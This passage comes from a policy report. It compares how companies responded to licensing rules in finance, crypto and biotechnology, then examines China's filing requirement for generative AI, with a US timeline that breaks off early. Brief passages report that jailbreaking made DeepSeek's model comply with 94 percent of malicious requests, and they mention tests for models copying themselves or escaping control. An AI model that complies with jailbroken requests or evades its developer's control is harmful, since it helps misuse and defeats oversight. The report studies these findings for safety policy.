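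*Vanishing Act*, a Reuters investigation (Levinson, 2015), reports that by December 2014 some American swaps markets had lost 95 percent of their trading volume in less than two years. In the spring of 2015, analysts noticed that hundreds of billions of dollars of trades by American banks had disappeared from the data. The banks' lobbying group argued in a memo, described by Treasury & Risk (2014), that removing the guarantees on the banks' foreign affiliates let those affiliates compete on equal terms with foreign banks. This was a fair point, since a foreign client that traded with a guaranteed affiliate could be subject to American rules that it would avoid by trading with a European bank.

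The banks booked the trades abroad, but much of the staff and risk probably stayed at home. Levinson reported that some people in the market believed the American banks were still responsible for the affiliates' losses. They may have been right, even though the guarantees were gone. In December 2007 Citigroup took on $49 billion of assets from investment funds it had set up. It had no legal duty to, but letting the funds collapse would have damaged its reputation. A bank would have similar reasons to rescue a London affiliate.

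Safety still fell by less than the volume of trading that moved abroad suggests, because European governments were introducing their own rules for swaps and the Federal Reserve continued to supervise each American banking group as a whole. The main harm was that, while the European rules were still incomplete, the CFTC could no longer monitor trades that could hurt American banks.

The CFTC responded slowly. In July 2014 it wrote to five large banks to ask about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, later proposed applying CFTC rules to affiliates without guarantees, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*. The proposal dealt with margin, the money each side sets aside to cover possible losses. It covered affiliates whose results appeared in their American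 parent's consolidated accounts, as *Double standards* describes. In *Regulating Cross-Border Swaps Transactions of US Banking Affiliates* (2015), the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of academics, also urged the agency to close the gap.

The CFTC adopted the margin rule in 2016. That October it proposed extending other swap rules in a similar way, but it did not finish before the Trump administration took office, and in 2020 it adopted a narrower rule instead. According to Finadium, the banks had pressed clients in 2013 to remove the guarantees from hundreds of thousands of contracts. A decade after the act passed, the agency had not fully reversed the effects.

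An AI lab could copy this maneuver. A foreign subsidiary could own a model's weights and sign the customer contracts while the researchers and safety team stayed in California. The safety work would not move, but the American regulator might lose its right to inspect it or to stop a release. To prevent this, a license could cover every model a company controls, whichever subsidiary trained it, as the margin rule covered every affiliate in a bank's consolidated accounts.

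### New York's license for cryptocurrency firms

In June 2015 New York became the first state to create a license specifically for cryptocurrency businesses, the BitLicense. According to Baker McKenzie's *The New York BitLicense in Brief* (2018), it applies to anyone who does such business in New York or with its residents, so a firm that moves its office to New Jersey still needs the license if it serves New York residents. Holders must meet requirements on capital, fraud, money laundering, privacy and computer security.

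ShapeShift, which let people exchange cryptocurrencies without opening an account, cut off New York customers about a week after the state issued the final rules (Roberts, 2015, *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations*). Fortune (2015) listed ten more companies that soon did the same, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex. According to Reason, 22 companies applied for the license and 10 announced that they would stop serving New Yorkers instead. WAMC, a public radio station, named Coinbase, itBit, Coinsetter and Bitreserve among those that stayed.

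Applying cost little by the standards of finance. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Execs Snub New York Despite Blockchain Push* reports that Kraken's chief executive put the legal costs at about $100,000. LocalBitcoins, a small trading site, said it could not afford to comply. For a company with customers worldwide, one state was apparently not worth the trouble of applying. Coinsetter also thought seriously about leaving, but its chief executive saw some marketing value in a license that would reassure customers.

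Delay made the decision easier. Fortune (2016) reported that the state official who designed the BitLicense left the regulator soon after finishing it, and that licensing stalled. Wieczner (2018) reported that only four companies obtained one in nearly three years, although a few others operated under a New York trust charter. Licensing of AI models could stall in the same way if the regulator's expertise depends on a few people.

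Kraken already had its headquarters in San Francisco, so it didn't move staff or the booking of trades when it left New York. It gave up its New York customers, who then had fewer firms to choose from. Until several large cryptocurrency companies collapsed in 2022, it was unclear whether the remaining firms were safer.

The license seems to have protected New Yorkers from the best-known failure. FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. Its American exchange had never opened to New York residents because it lacked the state's permission.

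But New Yorkers did lose access to their money at Celsius, which paid interest on customers' cryptocurrency and lent it out. Celsius served New Yorkers without a New York license. After it failed in 2022, the state's attorney general sued its founder and said the victims included more than 26,000 New Yorkers. A market-access rule works only if firms obey it or the regulator catches violators in time.

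Gemini is a more awkward case for supporters of licensing, because New York's own regulator supervised it. Gemini offered customers interest on their cryptocurrency, which it passed to another firm, Genesis, to lend out. In November 2022 Genesis froze withdrawals. According to the attorney general, at least 29,000 New Yorkers had money in the program. Customers recovered nearly all their cryptocurrency in 2024, after the state regulator pressed Gemini to help repay them, so supervision may have been more useful after the failure than before it. A fair test would compare losses per resident in New York with those in other states, but the lawsuits do not provide those figures.

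Gemini's customers dealt with a supervised company, but the risk came from what its partner did with their money. An AI license could have the same weakness if it covered the lab that develops a model but not the companies that connect the model to bank accounts or computer networks.

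## Gene technology and stem-cell research

Biotechnology research is a closer parallel to an AI lab than swaps trading is. A bank can move a contract abroad with a signature, but a biology laboratory needs a building, special equipment, access to the sewers and scientists willing to work there. Since the 1970s, scientists and companies have warned several times that strict rules would drive research away. Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated gene splicing within the city, Germany passed a national law on gene technology, and the US government limited its funding for research on human embryonic stem cells.

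### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on these discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, with the lightest precautions, to P4, with the strictest. They did not bind private companies, and Congress never passed a law that did.

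That same month a newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, held public hearings. The city council then halted recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, to judge the danger. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) followed the board's advice. It banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines compulsory, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

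Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, used company records and city archives to trace what happened next. Some scientists did face obstacles. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that the city prohibited experiments the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delays and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research site.

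The ordinance applied only within the city, so companies could have avoided it by locating outside Cambridge. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, considered doing so in 1980. One of its investors warned about the Cambridge committee and suggested neighboring cities. But Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and the neighboring cities turned out to be less predictable. Officials in Malden, which the company also considered, were worried about its work too, whereas in Cambridge, a Biogen executive wrote, "the battle" had already "been fought".

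The Genetics Institute, another new company, first looked for a site in the cities next to Cambridge. In early 1981 it proposed a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting to question the plan, the city's aldermen would not issue a permit, and the city began to consider a complete ban. The company then turned to Boston, which had no rules either. Hundreds of residents attended hearings there, and Boston eventually adopted an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The Genetics Institute opened in Boston, but the site had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

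By then Biogen had helped to rewrite the Cambridge rules. The city had repealed the original ordinance by mistake in 1978, and the error came to light only when Biogen asked to open a laboratory. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected to a yearly permit review, because the city could then withdraw permission after Biogen had spent millions of dollars on its plant. Even a company with a 95 percent chance of passing each review would have only a 77 percent chance of passing five in a row. In April 1981 the council settled on a single approval followed by annual inspections.

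The revised ordinance also made companies share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still divides the cost of the committee's staff and consultants among permit holders. The companies did much of the safety work themselves. Biogen, for instance, agreed to sterilize its waste before it reached the sewers, and the city checked. A government without much money could oversee AI labs in a similar way, although a regulator that depends on fees has the problem already seen at the FDA.

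The system remained in place after an accident in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer questions from city officials, but Biogen opened a larger plant in Cambridge the following year.

### Did the rules help?

Scheffler argues that the ordinance helped the industry grow, largely because of how companies paid for their buildings. Investors would pay for research but not for construction, so biotechnology firms needed bank loans. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to another use. Bankers could not judge the value of future discoveries, but they could check whether a company had a permit, and both lenders and landlords asked the city committee for proof of one. The committee could also work quickly. When Repligen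 needed a working laboratory by January 23, 1986, the committee scheduled its final inspection for January 21.

The industry eventually asked for more rules of this kind. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and about 90 communities in the Boston area had such rules by 2024. In Cambridge, 130 biotechnology companies hold permits, according to Cambridge Day.

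The universities were probably a more important cause of this growth. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's research, notes that local professors helped found some of the leading companies. Strict local rules were clearly not necessary for success, since the San Francisco Bay Area also became a biotechnology center and some companies there avoided towns with such rules. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because of protests in Berkeley, and Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville.

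The evidence from Somerville and Boston supports a narrower claim, that among cities about equally close to Harvard and MIT, two companies preferred a strict rule they understood to the risk of an unknown one. Two companies are a small sample, and companies that never considered Cambridge would not appear in its records. The finding still matters for AI because AI labs also need expensive buildings. Lenders to a data center would want to know that a regulator could not easily stop it from operating.

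It is hard to tell whether the ordinance made anyone safer. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research, in the city or elsewhere. Since places with lighter rules had the same result, the early fears were probably exaggerated.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

Hoechst, a chemical and drug company in Frankfurt, wanted to produce human insulin from genetically engineered bacteria. Such insulin had been on sale in the United States since 1982. Germany had safety guidelines for gene technology but no binding rules for production plants, and environmental groups used the lack of binding rules to delay the project. According to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*, state officials approved the project's second stage and then reversed their decision. The nearly finished plant, which had cost $38 million, stood idle from 1987.

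In November 1989 a court in Kassel ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* quotes the court's reasoning that nobody could build such a plant until parliament specifically allowed gene technology. Hoechst had therefore lost years because no such law existed.

Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in June 1990. The law sorted work by safety level and required companies to notify the authorities or get their permission. Hoechst still did not receive temporary permission for a trial run until January 1993, or approval for production until mid-1994. The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994) reports that the final application had been pending for more than two years.

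The same law could evidently produce quick decisions as well as slow ones. Behringwerke, a Hoechst subsidiary, had permission to make the kidney drug EPO by the end of 1990, about six months after the law took effect. A patent dispute with the American company Amgen then kept it from starting production.

Parliament relaxed the Act in a revision that took effect on December 22, 1993. The Pharma Letter's *German call for change in EU gentech laws* reports that the revision simplified and sped up approvals, and that German companies then blamed European Union rules instead.

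### Did the German law drive companies to America?

AICGS (2011), an American institute that studies Germany, makes the strongest version of the claim. It says that the 1990 Act stunted German biotechnology, that several chemical companies moved research abroad, and that thousands of entrepreneurs left. Bain, in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence*, had already described an "exodus" that included BASF, Bayer and Henkel. The histories of the three largest German chemical companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, support the claim to very different degrees.

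BASF is the best example, but the Act came too late to have caused its move. The company chose the eastern United States in the fall of 1988 and signed a contract for a site in Worcester, Massachusetts, in February 1989, more than a year before parliament passed the Act. Its venture director, Peter Moesta, later said at a conference that Leff covered for the trade press that public hostility had pushed the company out, as the Green Party, the Social Democrats and the churches came to see recombinant DNA as a danger comparable to nuclear power. Politics did matter, since a company can respond to a law it expects.

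BASF also chose the United States because it was the company's second-largest market, with $5.6 billion in annual sales, and because BASF had factories there but no research. To choose a region within the country, the company scored six factors, giving the most weight to regulation, followed by science and the supply of qualified staff. On that basis it chose Massachusetts, the state best known for local rules on recombinant DNA, where the Worcester site already had its permits.

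Germany lost the new jobs and the $84 million building, but the German scientists mostly stayed where they were. BioWorld reports that BASF recruited all 155 of the center's new employees locally, and that its president thought the biotechnology group at the German headquarters "still prospers".

Bayer's case is much weaker evidence that German regulation drove research abroad. *Internationales Innovationsmanagement* (Dolata 1994), a German study of the drug industry's move into gene technology, traces Bayer's American laboratories to companies it bought in the 1970s. One of these purchases gave Bayer a laboratory in Berkeley, where it developed a genetically engineered treatment for hemophilia. That project began in 1980, ten years before the Act. Bayer was also expanding its research in Japan, and Dolata concludes that flight from German regulation hardly explains the pattern.

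Hoechst had the most reason to complain about regulation, but it kept most of its gene-technology work in Germany and France. Its best-known American investment was a 1981 deal with Massachusetts General Hospital, in which it paid about $70 million for a new department of molecular biology in exchange for rights to the department's results. Hoechst was paying for access to scientists it could not find at home. An AI lab might likewise open an office near a good university regardless of the local rules.

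These histories do not test the claim about entrepreneurs. Germany did have few biotechnology start-ups, but Casper (1999), in *National institutional frameworks and high technology*, attributes this to scarce venture capital, rigid careers for scientists and managers, and weak incentives inside companies. Start-ups multiplied after the law was loosened in 1993, but the government also began a contest for regional biotechnology funding in 1995, and a stock market for young companies opened in 1997, so we cannot attribute the increase to the looser law alone.

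The German rules applied to production in Germany, but patients could still get drugs made elsewhere. Dolata counted 176 genetically engineered products among about 57,000 medicines approved in Germany in early 1993. Most came from foreign companies, or from German companies that sold or made them under license. A country that licensed the training of AI models but not their sale could likewise end up with residents using foreign models and a regulator that learned little about how developers had built them.

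### The American limits on stem-cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The research was controversial because isolating the cells normally destroys an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay only for research on cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in the laboratory) that already existed. This rule restricted funding and did not require a license. Researchers with private or state money could still create new lines if their state allowed it and they kept that work physically separate from federally funded projects.

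The restriction became tighter as the approved lines aged. Levine (2006) reports in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that Bush had expected more than sixty lines to qualify, but five years later only 21 had. Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in treatments.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much research the United States lost to funding limits. It counted the later papers, in the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, it did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, which American scientists also pioneered in 1998 and which faced no funding limit.

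American output was about 59 percent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006), by Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick, used a different method and also found that the American share began to fall in 2001.

The most surprising result is that output in 2001 was already 51 percent below the expected level. Furman and colleagues estimate that a paper appears six months to a year after the research begins, so a policy announced in August could explain little of that drop. They point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put funding applications on hold. This explanation is plausible, but stem-cell skills may also have spread abroad faster than skills in RNA interference.

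Researchers at the 25 leading universities had almost fully recovered soon after 2003, while those elsewhere still had not by 2007. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. A scientist could keep working on the problem without moving abroad by finding a partner in a country with looser rules.

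The estimated loss depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cells with other kinds of stem cell, American output was significantly lower only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less than the one with RNA interference, because scientists could easily switch from one kind of stem cell to another.

Stem-cell scientists apparently had opportunities to move abroad but did not commonly take them. Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists and researchers in less controversial fields. According to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*, the stem-cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. These figures count job offers, not moves, and many of the offers came from California, where voters had approved $3 billion for stem-cell research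 in 2004. Levine adds in a working paper that scientists in states with restrictive policies were especially mobile.

### The British license

British law was stricter than American federal law in that it also covered privately funded research. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, it is a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a license. Each license covers one project for at most three years. Applicants must show that the project needs embryos, that it serves a purpose listed in law and that the donors consented. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. In January 2001 Parliament added the study of serious diseases to the list of purposes, after a vote of 366 to 174 in the House of Commons.

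In the same year, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, moved to Britain. He had decided to leave before Bush announced the funding limits and, according to Levine, cited political uncertainty as a main reason. Miodrag Stojkovic moved to Newcastle from Germany, which prohibited the creation of new stem-cell lines. In 2004 the Newcastle team won the first British license to create cloned human embryos.

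These individual careers do not establish a general movement to Britain. Stojkovic had left for Spain by 2006. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes that Singapore was attracting British scientists. Levine reports that most analysts considered a large migration to Britain unlikely. *Growing Stem Cells* adds that, even after the American limits, countries with permissive policies had less money for the field than the United States.

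The British case shows that a compulsory license need not repel researchers. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries stem-cell scientists preferred. British policy was permissive about the research itself, although its rules for getting permission were strict. Personal ties mattered too, since China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin.

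### What made strict rules tolerable

Certainty mattered most in these cases, but only when the rule offered a way to get permission. Germany's ban on creating stem-cell lines was clear, but it still gave scientists a reason to leave. Britain banned research on late embryos and Cambridge banned P4 experiments, but both had a known procedure for everything else. The worst position was to face determined opponents with no rule in place, as Hoechst and the Genetics Institute did. A country that declines to license AI could have the same problem if courts or officials can still block a model without saying in advance what would satisfy them.

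The evidence on the speed of licensing is thinner. Repligen would have missed its deadline if the city had taken a month longer, while Hoechst survived a much longer delay with its German operations largely intact. Hoechst could wait because it had thousands of other products and demand for insulin would last. A new AI lab with one model would be more like Repligen, and its model would lose value every month.

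The rules lasted because the public consented to them. The Cambridge board gave residents a direct part in the decision, and the British law followed years of inquiry and open votes in Parliament. Money also helped win people over. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object, and Vellucci, by then hoping for jobs and tax revenue, privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that the company was welcome. Easier approval may not be enough without public consent. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina and stopped developing genetically modified crops for Europe. According to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*, the company blamed resistance from consumers and politicians.

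A limit on public funding like Bush's would have little effect on frontier labs, which rely on private money. It could do more harm to university researchers who study AI safety with government grants, especially at universities without wealthy donors.

An AI regulator would find it harder to offer the certainty Biogen wanted. Gene splicing turned out to be safer than many had feared, so officials could keep the rules stable or relax them. AI models are becoming more capable, so a regulator may have to tighten its requirements as new dangers appear. It could still limit the uncertainty by publishing its tests before a developer starts training and by requiring new evidence of danger before it adds conditions to an approved project.

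## China's filing requirement for generative AI services

China has required companies to clear generative AI services with the government since August 15, 2023, longer than any other country. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies introduced the requirement in rules known as the Interim Measures. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the rules cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and complete a filing.

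*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that China's filing requirement applies in practice to every AI service open to the public, even if a foreign company developed it. The requirement is therefore a market-access rule.

### How a company gets a filing

The Interim Measures say little about advance clearance. They refer back to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company launch first and report basic information within ten working days. The CAC kept that older algorithm register and added a much stricter review for generative models, although no law sets out the procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the review. A company with a new chatbot typically goes through these steps:

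1. The company enters its algorithm in the older register, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and compiles documents for the CAC, including a safety report, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the CAC's provincial office, and officials or their contractors question the model.
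4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again.
5. After a national review, the CAC issues a filing number and the company can open the service.

The lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat the cycle for a long time.

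The filing process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*. In the earlier invented example, a wait of just over two and a half months would eliminate the entrant's entire expected gain, even if approval were certain.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing requirement is a license. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said many firms only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compared the process to licensing because officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the later evidence better. Pi and colleagues classify the filing as approval before sale and note that opening a service without a filing number is illegal.

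### The tests and the pass marks

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out much of what the tests require of companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published the English version as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is officially a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark for filings in practice.

The standard lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must contain none of them. A company must also sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Tech Jacks Solutions reports minimums of 2,000 test questions and 10,000 blocked keywords.

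A company could easily pass a content test by making its model refuse most questions. The standard therefore requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. An earlier version from 2024, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, had a separate test in which the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of one set of questions and no more than 5 percent of another.

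The organizations that drafted the 2025 standard included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, as well as newer labs such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. The newer labs' involvement makes it less likely that the tests suit only incumbents, a common problem with American licensing boards. Most of the testing happens inside the companies, as in the American drug system.

### The lighter route for applications

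A company that only connects its product to a model that has already been filed can use a simpler procedure called registration. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) explains that the local CAC office handles registration and looks mainly at the application, since the CAC has already reviewed the model. The company still needs its own content filters, complaint process and privacy protections. Registration can take several weeks to several months.

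A company cannot use the simpler registration route if it changes a model's weights or runs an open-weight model itself. A tutoring company could register an app that sends questions to Alibaba's model, but it would probably need a full filing if it downloaded the model and retrained it on its own lessons. The rule makes it easier for a small firm to become a customer of an established lab than to start modifying models, which is one way to become a developer.

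Because China's rules cover developers as well as the businesses adapting their models, they should avoid the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues describe.

### Who has obtained clearance

Several companies opened chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. They included Baidu and SenseTime but also the start-ups Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was less than five months old.

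The table shows how the totals have grown since then. The first three filing totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2026 totals from Sabio. The 2024 registration total is derived from MLex's figures.

| Date | Filings | Application registrations |
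|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| August 2024 | 188 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |

These totals agree with official announcements. In December 2025 the CAC said more than 700 products had completed filing, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). The CAC announced 48 more filings for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April. The June total therefore implies 120 filings in May and June.

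Far fewer than 988 companies have trained a model from scratch. Kendra Schaefer studied 3,739 generative tools that companies had entered in the two official lists by April 2025, including simple ones such as product-photo generators. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* reports that companies called 971 of them "large models". Schaefer thinks most of these were probably lightly adjusted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Organizations with ties to the state accounted for about 22 percent of the tools. In a later count, Qian also found that private companies dominated both the development and use of models.

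Most organizations in the older register have little experience with the process. Pi and colleagues found that 76 percent of the 3,787 organizations in the register had only one entry, while Tencent had 33. DeepSeek had only two, so a major developer can also have few entries.

No published figures show whether small firms wait longer than large ones. Beijing has about 30 percent of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), and says one-on-one guidance has cut its average filing time to two months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) does not break this average down by company size. If the CAC resembles the American drug regulator, companies that its reviewers already know would complete the process faster.

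Established firms have a clearer advantage when they update their models. Qian found that the official lists mostly record families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Companies are supposed to report changes, and officials may examine some updates privately. But if new versions seldom need a full review, an incumbent can release them immediately, while a newcomer has to wait months to release its first model.

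### Whether the requirement deterred entry

The CAC lists the services that complete filing but not those that give up. According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology publication 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, about 45 percent of which had filings. Academic institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have planned to offer a public service. If none of those 60 had a filing, about 56 percent of the rest did. The companies without filings might have been waiting, selling only to businesses or avoiding the process.

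Local governments also pay companies to file. Qian reports that dozens of cities offer 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) per filing. These rewards probably attract companies that adapt other firms' models, since the money could exceed their compliance costs, but they are too small to make much difference to a lab spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Some districts also subsidize customers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area pays up to half the cost of using a model, but only if the model has a filing, according to its voucher guide, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*. Filing totals therefore partly reflect local subsidies.

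Far more generative AI companies are missing from the filing totals than appear in them. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026), but only 240 services completed filing in those months. Many of the new companies may have no public product, and some may be ignoring the rules. By July 2026, the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a campaign against AI misuse, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Missing filings were one of the campaign's several targets.

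The evidence rules out the strongest prediction, that advance clearance would leave the market to a few incumbents. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both founded in 2023, became leading labs under the system, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have listed their shares in Hong Kong. But nobody knows how many more labs would have entered without the filing requirement. The Chinese market was also largely closed to the strongest American models, so the same delay might do more harm to an entrant that had to compete with them.

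### Research, open weights and foreign models

The Interim Measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, noted that this excludes research and internal applications. A lab can therefore train a model of any capability and use it internally for months before release without filing. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a training license partly to cover those stages.

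The rules regulate services and do not mention publishing weights. A lab can post its weights online, and the duty to file then falls on any company that uses them to run a public service in China. People who download the model for private use do not have to file, and neither do companies serving customers abroad. This probably makes open-weight release more attractive to a lab awaiting clearance, but a lab that needs the CAC's approval for its own chatbot has a reason not to publish anything that would anger officials.

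A company can also respond by launching abroad first or selling only to businesses, as Bit Wise suggested some might. A few have gone further, including the AI agent company Manus, which relocated to Singapore, though filing was not the only possible reason.

The requirement is a much higher barrier for foreign models. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it. A Chinese company cannot use the lighter registration for an app that relies on an overseas model if that model has no filing. Schaefer found only 13 foreign multinationals in the official lists, accounting for 0.5 percent of the tools. Most had added AI to an existing business, as IKEA did with its shopping assistant. The filing requirement is not the only obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

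### Which dangers the tests cover

The 31 risks in the national standard fall into five groups, most of which follow the principles in the Interim Measures.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Calls to overturn the socialist system, damage to the nation's image, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
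| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of business secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

The list has no category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or for a model that escapes its developer's control. Some dangerous answers would count as illegal content, and the standard separately tells companies to check their software for security flaws and hidden backdoors. But the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected officials to concentrate on content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) concludes that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, with much less attention to catastrophes.

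The 90 percent pass mark also suits ordinary content better than severe misuse. A chatbot that gives one offensive answer in ten is a nuisance. If a model gave usable weapons instructions one time in ten, a person who asked ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting them, assuming independent attempts. Filters outside the model would stop some of those answers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

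Some evidence suggests that clearance has not made Chinese models hard to misuse. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models, which the company had already released to the Chinese public. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The testers worked for a rival government. They also ran the downloaded weights, so the results do not show how DeepSeek's filtered service in China would have behaved.

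A governance framework that a Chinese national standards committee updated in September 2025 discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. Work on severe risks is therefore mostly voluntary, whereas companies must do the political work that filing requires before they can open a chatbot to the public.

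Critics regard this as the main purpose of the system. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) argues that the government is building political requirements into the design and operation of AI models. A filter that blocks criticism of the government protects the government and deprives users of information, and the amount companies spend on it doesn't measure how much safer the public is. Outsiders also cannot see the test results, and Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can verify everything companies submit.

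The case for the system is that officials already have much of what a frontier AI regulator would need. They can question a model before release, require changes and keep a service closed until the company makes them. They also have numerical standards and a lighter procedure for low-risk applications. Pi and colleagues point out that the CAC has extended the same structure from recommendation algorithms to generative AI and then to labeling AI-generated content.

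Zhang and colleagues propose using the filing requirement to address severe risks, by requiring developers to test for catastrophic abilities and to commit in advance to safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level. Besides adding new test questions, the Cyberspace Administration of China would have to examine major new versions of models that already have a filing, and find some way to cover internal use and published weights.

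## Federal control of model releases in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. American law has no requirement like the one in China, where companies know that a public chatbot needs a filing number.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which creates voluntary early access for the government |
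| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
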